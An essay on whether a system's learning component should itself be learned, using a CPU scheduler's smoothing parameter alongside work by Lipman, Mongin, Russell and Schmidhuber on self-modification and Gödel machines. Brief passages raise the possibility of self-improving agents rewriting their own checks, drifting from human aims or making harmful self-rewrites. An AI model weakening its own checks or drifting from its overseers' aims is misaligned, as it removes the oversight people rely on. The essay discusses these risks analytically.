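# Should the learning part of a system itself be learned? Self-modification and the choice of what stays fixed

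## The regress of learning components

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to experience. One part acts, and another, the learning component, adjusts the part that acts. A designer usually writes the learning component by hand, which raises the question of whether the system could learn it too. If so, the same question would apply to whatever did that learning, and so on. Philosophers call such a chain a regress. It occurs in machine learning, economics and the theory of knowledge, and people in all these fields disagree about where it should end.

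### A scheduler that forecasts

Operating systems contain a small case of it. Several programs are usually waiting for the processor, and the scheduler picks which one runs next. The order matters a good deal. The University of Cambridge's *Scheduling Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, has an example with three jobs of 24, 3 and 3 time units. If the long job goes first, the average wait is 17 units; if it goes last, the average wait is 3. Running the shortest job first gives the lowest average wait possible, but the scheduler doesn't know in advance how long a job will run, so it has to forecast. A common method is exponential smoothing:

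new forecast = *a* × last run + (1 − *a*) × old forecast

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* = 1/2, the first forecast is 10, and the runs are 6, 4, 6, 4, 13, 13 and 13, then the forecast after the first run is half of 6 plus half of 10, which is 8. The later forecasts are 6, 6, 5, 9, 11 and 12. The forecast falls during the short runs, is too low by 8 at the first run of 13, and then closes half of the remaining gap after each run.

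The designer chooses *a* based on what he or she believes about the system, according to the University of Cambridge slides. The forecast nearly repeats the last run when *a* is near 1 and hardly moves from the initial guess when *a* is near 0. *Operating System Concepts* (Silberschatz, Galvin and Gagne, 2013), a widely used textbook, gives 1/2 as the common setting.

Suppose instead that the system chooses. It runs three forecasters side by side, with *a* at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and uses whichever has the smallest total error over recent runs. Just after the first run of 13, they stand like this:

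| *a* | Error on runs 3, 4 and 5 | Total, last two runs | Total, last three runs | Forecast for run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2, 3.7, 6.0 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 2, 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.4, 1.7, 8.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.3 |

If "recent" means the last two runs, the system picks 0.2 for *a* and forecasts 8.2; if it means the last three, it picks 0.5 and forecasts 9. The next run lasts 13, so 0.8 would have come closest, but the system doesn't pick it with either window. The system now learns *a*, but a person chose the length of the window, and that length changes what the scheduler does. One could also run several windows side by side and compare their records over a longer stretch, but someone would then have to choose the length of that stretch.

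Forecasters have built systems of this kind. Gardner (1983), in *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter*, re-examined a method that Chow published in 1965. The method computes three forecasts each period, one with the current *a* and the others with *a* 0.05 higher and 0.05 lower, and moves *a* to a neighbouring value if that value has done better. Chow set the step by hand, along with the starting value of 0.10 and the limits of 0.10 and 0.90, and reported that the method beat a fixed *a* of 0.1 on 68 of 69 series. Gardner found that Chow had left a term out of the formula for series with a trend, which biased the comparison towards the adaptive version, and reran the four series that were still available. The adaptive version won clearly on one of them. On each of the other three, at least one of two fixed settings (0.1 and 0.2) did better. Four series is very few,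 as Gardner concedes, and choosing the better of two fixed values after seeing the results somewhat favours the fixed settings. Even so, Gardner's results make Chow's 68 out of 69 look hard to believe.

Chow tried adjusting *a* using either the latest error or a smoothed average of past errors, and found no difference in accuracy. So there is always an unlearned choice, but the choice of window may matter less in practice than it does in the table above. *Adaptive-response-rate single exponential smoothing (Trigg & Leach)*, a manual page for Infor's commercial software, describes a method that calculates *a* automatically from smoothed forecast errors but leaves a similar choice to the user, who sets a second smoothing constant called beta.

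### Levels, fixed base, improver and judge

The parts can be numbered by what they act on. Level 0 acts on the task; in the scheduler, it picks the job with the shortest forecast. Level 1 adjusts level 0; here it is the smoothing formula, which revises the forecasts after each run. Level 2 adjusts level 1 by choosing *a*. A rule that tuned the window would be at level 3.

*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) places one learning loop a level above another if what the system learns in the first should improve the learning in the second. The loop that chooses *a* is a level above the smoothing formula, because a better *a* makes the formula learn faster or more steadily. A loop that only goes through the waiting jobs one by one does not add a level, however deeply a programmer nests it.

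The *fixed base* is everything a system uses but never revises, at any level. The scheduler's fixed base includes the window length at the top level, the form of the smoothing formula at level 1, and the rule of running the shortest job first at level 0. Adding a level 3 to tune the window length would leave the other two fixed.

The *improver* is the procedure that proposes changes to a system, and the *judge* is the procedure that decides whether to keep them. In Chow's method, the improver proposes *a* plus or minus 0.05 and the judge compares errors. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, uses "improver" more broadly for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, which includes the judge. Separating the two is useful because a designer can let one be revised and keep the other fixed.

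*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system with roughly this split. A language model proposes rules for a robot agent, following instructions in two parts. The first part, the "method text", tells the model how to analyse failures and write rules, and an outer loop can rewrite it. The second part contains the data, the output format and a set of protected constraints, and stays as the researchers wrote it. A separate check rejects any new method text that contains an instruction to weaken a check. The outer loop is also fixed, so the system can change its method for proposing rules but not the procedure that revises that method.

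### The predator and the boundary

In 2019 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the regress in a parable. An agent spends much of its time on one slow computation that it needs for its decisions. It diverts some effort to finding a faster algorithm and finds one almost at once, which benefits all its later decisions. Encouraged, it builds a procedure for deciding when to spend effort on such improvements. That procedure is a first draft, so the agent improves it, and this helps too. Some levels later, the agent is refining a procedure for improving a procedure for improving a procedure, and it has not moved for a very long time when a dumb, fast predator eats it.

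After each episode, nostalgebraist asks whether the agent could have anticipated the result and acted on that knowledge. The question is harder than the joke suggests, because the first steps up were worth taking and the last one looked much the same to the agent. Someone can work out afterwards how long a faster algorithm takes to save as much time as the search for it took, but the agent has to decide whether to search before it knows whether a faster algorithm exists.

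The parable leads nostalgebraist to divide a system into two parts. The *interior* is everything the system treats as open to improvement, including any procedure it has tested against alternatives. The *boundary* is the outermost layer, where limited resources force the testing to stop. If a business reviews its projects and also reviews how it does those reviews, the projects and the project reviews are both in the interior. If it never examines how it does the second kind of review, that practice is in the boundary. On this view, the boundary deserves the least trust because it has had the least scrutiny, yet anyone who fully explains why the system spent its effort as it did ends up appealing to it.

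The boundary is close to the fixed base but not identical to it. Nostalgebraist places a part in the interior if someone has tested it against alternatives, and a part belongs to the fixed base if the running system does not revise it. An engineer might try many values of *a* on old records, settle on 0.3 and ship it. That number is in the scheduler's fixed base, but for the engineer it is well inside the interior. How a part is classified depends largely on where one draws the edge of "the system", including whether the people who maintain it fall inside.

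Replying to the post, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, divided the boundary into a *floor* and a *ceiling*. He first described the floor as the foundations a system reasons with, such as a set of axioms or, in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the model of the game that lets it search ahead. The ceiling was the point where deliberation about how to think stops and the system relies on quick heuristics, like AlphaGo's networks for proposing and evaluating moves. He thought changing the floor was riskier because the system uses the floor to build the ceiling. A change to the floor therefore tends to shift the ceiling a lot, while changing the ceiling doesn't change the floor.

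Another commenter objected that the ceiling is simply the highest level, the thing the programmers told the algorithm to do, such as AlphaGo's rule for updating its networks. Demski then redefined the ceiling as the fixed outermost structure, such as the update rule for a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the floor as the fast, lowest-level content, such as the weights themselves. These definitions fit the numbered levels better. The scheduler's ceiling is the comparison that selects *a*, and its floor is the current set of forecasts.

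The warning about risk applies less well here. Demski himself says that weights are relatively easy to adjust, and the effect of one bad forecast in the scheduler fades within a few runs. But his reason for the warning, which is about dependence, still applies. Replacing the smoothing formula alters all three forecasts and every comparison among them, while changing the window alters, at most, which *a* wins.

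### Three ways out

Vilalta and Drissi (2002), in *A Perspective View and Survey of Meta-Learning*, describe the regress while sketching a program that would choose its own inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well). The component that chooses the bias has a fixed bias of its own, and so would any learner placed above it. They leave open how to stop what they call an "apparently infinite chain of meta-learners". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe the same problem with AI agents that improve other agents, where adding another level only moves the problem up.

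The simplest response is to stop adding levels at some point and leave the top one unlearned. Every program that runs does this, so the interesting question is whether its designer had a good reason to stop there rather than one level earlier or later.

A second response to the regress is to let a learning component improve itself. One reply to nostalgebraist suggested that the procedures would look much alike after the first few levels, so level 3 could optimise both level 2 and itself. A system that can change its own improver is *self-referential*. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) argues for this design on the grounds that ordinary meta-learning (learning, from many tasks, how to learn a new one) usually just moves the hand-engineering up a level. Zhang and colleagues put the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into a single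 program that can edit all of its own code. This left less of the system fixed, but in their main experiments the underlying language models, the evaluation procedure and the rule for selecting which agents to build on still did not change.

The third response is to follow the chain to its limit. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) considers someone who can take either $100 or a payment that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The person could choose at once or do some computing first. There are many ways to compute, so the person could also first work out which one to use, and there may be several ways to do that too. Each round enlarges the set of options. Lipman proves that the process reaches a fixed point, a set of options to which another round adds nothing new. Infinitely many rounds, one for each whole number, are not always enough to reach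 it, so the proof continues into transfinite sequences.

This is not alarming, because in Lipman's account the economist goes through the rounds to find the right model of the person, and the person does not have to. The theorem therefore supports a way of modelling limited rationality but does not provide a procedure that a scheduler could run. Demski points to something closer to a procedure, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He describes it as taking the fixed point of all the higher levels at once, but adds that it is far too slow for a real agent, so an agent using it would be the one the predator eats. A faster approximation might avoid this problem, but asking whether a better approximation exists restarts the regress.

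Philosophers have long sorted answers to a parallel regress, about reasons for beliefs, in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, foundationalists let a chain of reasons end, some coherentists let it circle back, and infinitists hold that it goes on without repeating. Infinitists accept that every chain anyone actually recites ends, and deny only that its last link is immune to challenge. Similarly, a program's chain of learning components has to stop somewhere at any given time, but its designers can later revise the component where it stops. The usual objection to circular reasoning applies less well to machines. Citing a belief in its own support adds nothing to it, whereas a program that rewrites its own improver can still test the result on a task, provided the test comes from outside the loop.

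Deciding which parts of a system should learn is separate from choosing values for the parts that don't, but discussions of the regress often confuse the two. Someone who leaves *a* fixed still has to choose its value. Gardner calls simulation on historical data the most objective way to do this, but notes that it may be infeasible in large forecasting systems and of little value for series with short histories, so many practitioners rely on judgement. Someone who lets the system learn *a* has to choose a window length by much the same means.

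## The case for stopping when another level no longer pays

A designer may leave the window length fixed because they think tuning it would take more resources than the improvement is worth. On this view, the top level of a system needs no special justification. Designers should keep adding levels of learning until the expected gain from another level no longer justifies the resources it would take.

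### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, gave this idea its best-known form around 1990. They considered an agent that can either act at once or compute for a while first, and defined the value of a computation roughly as follows:

value = expected utility of the action chosen after computing − expected utility of the action chosen now − cost of computing

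Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The agent runs whichever computation has the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops computing and acts. *Selecting Computations* (2012) traces this approach to 1968, when Matheson noted that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the rule to language models, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses it for computer-operating agents that must decide when to call a tool or check a result.

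In Lipman's example, a person chooses between $100 and a payment that depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. Suppose the payment is $200 if the number isn't prime and nothing if it is, and the person thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it isn't. The payment is then worth $80 on average, so without computing, the person takes the $100. A program that determined whether the number is prime would let the person get $200 in 40 per cent of cases and $100 in the rest, or $140 on average. The program is therefore worth running if it costs less than the $40 difference.

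Computing produces a gain only when it changes the choice. If the program reports a prime, the person takes the $100 they would have taken anyway and gains nothing. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) therefore defines the gain by comparing the old choice with the new one, judging both by what the agent believes after computing.

Looking only one step ahead can make useful computations look worthless. Suppose a cheaper test comes out positive for 90 per cent of numbers that aren't prime and for 65 per cent of primes. One positive result raises the chance that the number isn't prime from 40 to 48 per cent, which makes the payment worth $96, so the person still takes the $100. They also take the $100 after a negative result, so one test alone is worth nothing. But two independent positive results raise the chance to 56 per cent and the value of the payment to $112, so running both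 tests is worth about $7 before costs.

The full definition avoids the problem. The version in *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes that the agent continues to compute optimally afterwards, and subtracts a penalty for all of that computation. This value is usually too hard to calculate, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), so programs approximate it, for instance by looking only one step ahead after all.

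The approximation can still work well. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that treating each step as if it were the last is wrong in general. Their Othello program used this approximation and still soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. This is only one game, but a rough estimate of the gain was clearly good enough there.

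### What another level costs

The same comparison applies to levels of learning, where computing time can rise quickly. Suppose a designer tries ten settings at each level and scores each setting by running the whole search below it. One level needs 10 runs, two need 100, three need 1,000 and four need 10,000. If each run takes a minute, three levels take about 17 hours and four take about a week.

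Nested search takes fewer resources in some systems. In the scheduler, forecasters with different values of *a* can all use data from the same jobs, so trying another value takes a little arithmetic and no extra jobs. The search becomes demanding when each trial needs fresh experience, for example because a setting changes what the system does and therefore what it observes.

Whether another level is worth adding also depends on how long the system will be in use. If a week of searching on one machine makes that machine 1 per cent more productive, it needs about 100 weeks to make up the time spent searching. If the designer can copy the result to a hundred similar machines, together they make up the time in about a week.

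Suppose that running each level uses 3 per cent of a system's output. The first level adds 8 per cent to output, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2. The designer should stop after two levels, because the third uses more than it adds. Three levels together still add more than they use (14 against 9), so a designer who compared only the totals would keep a level that lowers net output. The table compares this case with one in which the gains don't shrink steadily.

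| Number of levels | Net gain if the levels add 8, 4 and 2 per cent | Net gain if the levels add 8, 2 and 9 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |

In the second case, a designer who stops at the first level that isn't worth adding ends up with 5 per cent and misses 10 per cent. This is the same mistake as ignoring the weak test for primes. So the simple stopping rule is safe only if gains shrink from level to level, and whether they do is an empirical question.

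### The estimate is a decision too

The designer in this example already knew the gains. In practice, someone has to estimate what a third level would add before building it. A guess takes little effort but may be badly wrong. A small trial is better but takes more work, and the designer has to decide how large to make it. The designer could use the value of computation to make that decision too, but would first have to estimate what the trial would be worth, which restarts the regress the rule was supposed to end.

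The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that an agent can seldom do this in full, because working out the best deliberation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that the problems grow with each further level of reasoning about reasoning. If an agent already reasons well, perfect reasoning about its reasoning will often reach the same solution using more resources. Some reasoning about reasoning can still be better than either none or perfect reasoning of this kind, but this doesn't settle how much an agent should do.

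### A firm that keeps revising its rule

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, accepts that every decision principle leads to a regress, since applying the principle is another decision, but he denies that this alone refutes a principle. He sees nothing absurd in game theorists' routine assumption that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever. He calls a regress harmless if the recommendation stops changing at some level and vicious if it never does.

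He then applies this test to optimisation, the principle of always choosing the best available option, using a model adapted from work he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988. In the model, a firm sets its output according to the wage. Say the best output is 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At the first level, the firm adopts the rule "100 if the wage is low, 60 if it is high".
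2. The firm has to pay programmers to work out a rule, and a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. At the second level, the firm counts this cost. When the wage is low, "always 100" gives the same output more cheaply, and when it is high, "always 60" does.
3. The firm now has a second-level rule: use "always 100" at a low wage and "always 60" at a high one. This rule also contains two distinct decisions and costs money to work out, so the third level replaces it for the same reason.

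The replacements never end because, as Mongin puts it, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost". The only exception is a firm whose best output is the same at every wage. That exception helps little, since a procedure that ignores the circumstances is usually irrational, as Thorstad (2022) points out in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*.

For a designer, though, the result is less worrying than it sounds. If all the single-decision rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at a low wage at every level, and only the rule that produces this number changes from one level to the next. The result also depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and Mongin says the regress could look completely different otherwise. He argues only that optimising is sometimes irrational.

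Mongin answers the possible objection that every other principle fails in the same way as optimisation. A firm could optimise up to some level and, at every higher level, keep the rule from the level below, which guarantees that its recommendation stops changing. He concedes that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. So a policy of stopping at a fixed level can be applied to itself without failing, but his argument doesn't help in choosing the level.

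### Lipman's transfinite construction

Lipman, who came across Mongin and Walliser's work only after finishing his own, reached a more reassuring conclusion by asking a different question. In the model of the firm, each level replaces the rule below it. In Lipman's model, each round keeps all the old options and adds new ones, and he asks whether the additions ever run out. The construction has these steps:

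1. Begin with the available actions (the $100 and the uncertain payment) and everything the person is unsure of about them.
2. Add every procedure that computes something about this uncertainty before picking an action.
3. Add the person's uncertainty about the new procedures, such as what they cost or whether a calculator can handle them.
4. Add the procedures for investigating that uncertainty, and continue in this way through every whole-numbered round.
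5. Pool the options from all of these rounds.

The pool can still be incomplete. The person could compute something about the first round's uncertainty, then something about the second's, and so on. This procedure draws on every round, so it doesn't belong to any of them. It never finishes, but a two-step procedure can also be missing from the pool. If the first computation has infinitely many possible results, the person can plan to investigate round 1 after the first possible result, round 2 after the second, and so on. Again, no single round contains the whole procedure.

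Lipman therefore treats the pool as a new starting point. He adds the missing procedures, then the uncertainty about them, and continues, pooling again after each endless run of rounds. To prove that this ends, he has to limit how many rounds' worth of uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though the limit can be infinite. Without one, there would always be more possible computations than the description of the person's uncertainty could cover. With one, set theory guarantees that some stages lie so far along the sequence that all the earlier rounds a procedure uses fall below some still earlier stage. The procedure is then already in the set, so nothing new appears and the process has reached its fixed point.

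An economist can therefore assume, without contradiction, that someone with limited reasoning ability picks what they see as the best option in the final set. The model of the firm counts a rule's cost only at the next level, but in Lipman's model the perceived value of a procedure already includes its perceived cost. These perceptions may be badly wrong. Lipman takes them as given and proves that a final set exists without showing how to build it. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

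A machine with a deadline needs less of this apparatus. If every step takes at least some minimum time, the machine can take only a limited number of steps before the deadline. If it also writes its results in a finite alphabet, and each computation draws on a limited, finite number of rounds, then the whole-numbered rounds are enough. But the theorem doesn't establish how many of those rounds are worth going through, or provide a way to find a good option before time runs out. In practice, the machine would have to act on its initial estimate of which option is best, and whatever produces that estimate is part of its fixed base.

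### What makes it rational to stop

Thorstad doubts that agents with limited powers face anything like Lipman's final problem. He thinks the effort needed to solve each higher problem rises rapidly while the benefit soon diminishes, but he asserts this without measuring it. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for one solution covering every level. He would separately judge an action, the deliberation behind it, and the choice of how to deliberate, each against the best alternative at its own level.

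Thorstad's main example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. He calls the answer and the shortcut behind it irrational, but not necessarily the mental monitoring that failed to stop the shortcut. To catch every bad shortcut, people would have to override all their shortcuts, and careful calculation takes too much effort for that. The scheduler is a similar case. All three of its forecasters were at least 6 units too low at the first run of 13. This was a bad result at level 0, but it doesn't show that choosing among the three was a waste of effort.

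On this account, an agent faces only the levels at which it can do something, and at a high level the best option may be to do nothing. Thorstad suggests that any twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. If so, stopping is rational whether or not the regress converges. This explains what makes a decision to stop correct, but not how an agent could tell that it has reached the right level. People may rely partly on feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, while a machine would need a designed signal, such as a recent rise in forecast errors.

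Another proposal, which Thorstad attributes to the philosopher Jon Elster, is to stop at some level and accept whatever is good enough. Thorstad replies that someone still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options. People often deliberate about those decisions too, so he can't see how the proposal stops the regress.

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people stop at some finite level every day, and asks what could make this rational. His answer, roughly, is that someone may stop once thinking further about how to decide is no longer obviously better than acting. This puts the burden of proof on continuing. Suppose a designer believes that a third level would bring a gain of between 1 and 5 per cent and a loss of 3 per cent. Adding it isn't obviously better, so the designer may stop. But adding it wouldn't be an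 obvious mistake either, so Lin's condition is better at justifying a decision to stop than at showing when to stop.

### Judging the base with one's present reasoning

Whatever level the designer stops at, something stays fixed, and one can ask why anyone should trust it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed the corresponding question about beliefs in a 2008 essay. One of his examples is an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. A learner who began by treating every proportion of red as equally likely puts the chance of red on the next draw at 4/11. Another, who assumed the urn started with ten balls of each colour, puts it at 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven must be red. Both have reasoned correctly from the same draws, and they disagree because they started from different assumptions.

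Yudkowsky also imagines minds that think an event becomes less likely the more often it has happened. When asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. They can justify their reasoning by its own rules, so a system's ability to justify its base in this way is weak evidence that the base is good.

Yudkowsky advises continuing to question every principle, using all of one's current reasoning, since there is nothing else to use. To decide whether to trust the preference for simple explanations, for example, one can ask how well it has worked, whether probability theory supports it, and whether the world looks like a place where it would work. If a principle fails, one replaces it and re-examines everything with the improved set. He distinguishes this from believing a sheet of paper that declares everything written on it true and gives the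 mass of a helium atom as 20 grams. Nothing about the sheet explains how its author could have learned the mass. We can at least begin to explain how human brains could come to know things, because natural selection would have removed brains that reasoned as badly as the imaginary minds.

A designer can treat the smoothing formula in the same way, by testing it on old records and checking whether job lengths in this system change slowly enough for it to work. This answers the complaint that a fixed base must be arbitrary. But the advice doesn't include a point at which to stop questioning, and someone who followed it with no limit on effort would end up like the agent in nostalgebraist's parable.

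### Choosing a program instead of a deliberation

Lipman, Thorstad and Lin mainly show that a designer can stop without being irrational. The value of computation is more helpful for deciding where to stop, especially in the form Russell and Subramanian gave it. They moved the choice from the running agent to the designer. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment.

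Russell and Subramanian discuss a chess program with a time limit for each move. By Good's standard, the program should examine whichever positions lead to the best move within the limit, but finding out which ones could take far longer than the limit. Bounded optimality requires only that no other program would do better on the same machine, counting the time each one spends deciding what to examine. A program with a crude rule for cutting off its search could meet this standard even though it wastes effort on many individual moves. They compare this change of standard to the change in moral philosophy from judging single acts to judging general policies.

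For the scheduler, this means comparing whole programs. The designer can build one version with a fixed *a*, one that learns *a* and one that also tunes the window, then run all three on the same records and count their running costs. The designer doesn't have to predict what the third version will add, and would also find the 10 per cent in the second column of the table, which the level-by-level rule misses. This requires building and testing a level that may turn out to be useless, but the designer does that work only once, before the scheduler has any jobs waiting.

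The designer must still decide which versions to build and how long to test them, usually by judgement. The comparison also holds only for jobs like those in the records. If the jobs change after the scheduler is in use, a level that made results 1 per cent worse in testing might start to improve them, and a scheduler built without that level cannot add it.

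## The case for a learner that can rewrite itself

A scheduler that cannot add a level has to wait for its maintainers to add one when its jobs change. Supporters of self-modifying systems think the same kind of dependence holds machine learning back. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) argues that an AI that can't improve itself "will always be limited by the abilities of human researchers".

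The argument starts from the claim that an improver can make only the changes its method allows. Chow's method keeps *a* between 0.10 and 0.90, so it can never try 0.95, even if that would work better. A new level that adjusted those limits would have limits of its own. The system therefore has to be able to change the improver too. Schmidhuber took this view in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994). An evolutionary search makes the same kinds of random change however long it runs, whereas a system that can revise its search might develop a cleverer one. He thought that, in principle, only the finite size of the hardware would seriously limit such a system.

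Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, make the case for agents that run on language models. They use "metacognition" for the process that assesses what an agent can do, plans what and how it should learn next, and checks whether the plan worked. In most current agents, people have designed this process in advance, and it stays the same as the agent learns. Liu and van der Schaar expect that to fail in two situations:

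- The tasks change. One system, STaR, tries problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Someone would have to redesign this loop before it could teach fine motor skills, for instance.
- The agent outgrows the process. If an agent gets better at producing answers faster than it gets better at checking them, a fixed loop that relies on its checking becomes less useful.

Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own next task and stores what it learns as small programs. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum written by experts. But Voyager's way of acquiring a skill is fixed, so the comparison supports letting an agent choose what to learn and leaves open whether it should change how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar say that few systems, if any, change how they learn, and that their hypothesis still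 needs systematic studies. They also don't want agents to have complete control, because an agent might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want.

The scheduler can apply the idea on a small scale. Suppose it can use a window of either two or three runs, and it compares them by their total forecast error over its current window. After the sixth run, the forecasts picked with the two-run window have a total error of 12.8 over the last two runs, and those picked with the three-run window have 12.7. Over the last three runs, the totals are 14.8 and 14.7. The scheduler therefore chooses three runs whichever window it started with, and the designer's initial choice no longer matters. With other records, each window might have had the lower error when the scheduler was using it to compare them, and the scheduler would then have kept whichever one the designer picked.

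### Undoing changes that have not paid off

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, consider a system that wants to collect reward faster than it has so far. To tell whether it is succeeding, it has to compare recent reward with earlier reward, which raises the question of how far back to look. This is the scheduler's window problem again. Their success-story algorithm measures from past checkpoints, and it drops a checkpoint when the changes made after it haven't paid off. It works like this:

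1. The system acts according to its *policy*, which is the part of it that can change. Some of its actions alter the policy. Before each alteration, the system saves the old values on a stack, a store from which it always removes the newest item first.
2. At a checkpoint, the system works out its reward per unit of time since the latest marker on the stack. It compares this with the rate since the marker before that, or since the start if there is no earlier one.
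3. If the first rate is higher, the system keeps its changes and adds a marker with the current time and total reward.
4. Otherwise, it restores the values it saved after the latest marker, removes that marker and repeats the comparison with the next one down. If no marker remains, it adds a new one and carries on.

Suppose the system has collected 10 units of reward by time 100, when it sets its first marker. It then makes change A. By time 200 it has 30 units, so it has earned 0.2 per time step since the marker, compared with 0.15 since the start. It therefore keeps A, sets a second marker and makes change B. By time 300 it has 45 units. The rate since the second marker is 0.15, but the rate since the first is 0.175, so the system undoes B. It keeps A because 0.175 is still above the rate since the start, which is 0.15.

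If *R* is the total reward at time *t*, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the totals at the surviving markers *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, then every checkpoint ends with

*R*/*t* < (*R* − *R*₁)/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R* − *R*₂)/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

The system credits each change with all the reward that came after it, including reward due to later changes. An early change that only makes later changes better can therefore survive, which matters for a system that is learning how to learn. But each change is also blamed for reward lost because of later changes. If B had stopped all reward between times 200 and 300, the system would have undone B and then found that the reward rate since the first marker was 0.1, the same as the rate since the start. It would therefore have undone A as well, although A had doubled the reward rate before B was made.

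In the fully self-modifying version, the policy is a table of probabilities for choosing simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping back to the start of the program. One instruction raises a chosen probability by 15 per cent. Since the system picks this instruction using the same table, it can change how it changes itself. Another instruction postpones the next checkpoint until a chosen number of non-zero rewards have arrived, so the system partly controls how long it is evaluated. Schmidhuber (2011) reports in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the system learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

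Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm, which can undo earlier changes, in a maze with seven goals. They began with the four easiest goals and added a harder one after every ten rounds. A search program looked for a short, fast set of instructions that led to each goal, and a fixed rule then made the successful instructions more likely in later searches. With each version at its best learning rate, the program needed about 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 0.87 million with it. After the fifth goal, for example, the instruction probabilities fitted one solution too closely. The algorithm undid some of the changes, and the search for the sixth goal went faster.

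The success-story algorithm also made the program less sensitive to the learning rate. With the algorithm, the program solved all the tasks in acceptable time at every rate tried, from 0.01 to 0.95. When the program carried its probabilities over to the next set of goals without the algorithm, only small rates worked.

These results are good evidence for undoing changes, but they provide little evidence about self-modification, since the rule that made the changes was fixed. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports that the self-modifying version solved a complex task in which the learner could see only part of its environment. That result is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether a fixed improver would have done as well. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee that the system will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed. It can keep a useless change if the tasks happen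 to get easier afterward, because the reward rate then rises anyway.

### Proving a rewrite before making it

The success-story algorithm makes a change first and finds out later whether it helped. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel, makes a change only after proving that it will help. The designer gives the machine a first program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe:

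- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware;
- what actions cost and which inputs count as reward;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment;
- the machine's own initial software;
- the utility function, such as the expected total reward from now until the machine stops working;
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

The search then tries out short programs that write proofs. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The machine looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement:

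expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of continuing with the present software

When the machine finds such a proof and still has time to act on it, it runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber mentions a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove that making this rewrite has higher utility than not making it, which may be easy to do without calculating either utility exactly.

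Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is optimal in the sense that making it has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The proof relies on the fact that "continuing with the present software" includes continuing to search, so its expected utility already takes into account whatever the machine might find later. If a rewrite would speed up the machine today but prevent a much better rewrite tomorrow, the machine won't be able to prove that it should switch. The effects of a rewrite on later rewrites count in the same way so, as Schmidhuber points out, the machine doesn't need separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on.

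The theorem holds only if the designer can write the utility function in the formal language and the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still describe the wrong environment, in which case the machine may find a valid proof for a harmful rewrite. The theorem also covers only the rewrites that the machine makes and doesn't guarantee that it will make any. Some improvements can't be proved from the axioms, and others have proofs that the machine can't find in the time it has.

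That second limit could be severe. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If the language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if the program needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher takes about 10²³ steps to finish running it, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber shows that this search is as good as any in a technical sense that ignores constant factors, but here the constant factor is 10²⁰. He points out that the machine can also improve the searcher, which would help a lot if it found a suitable proof early.

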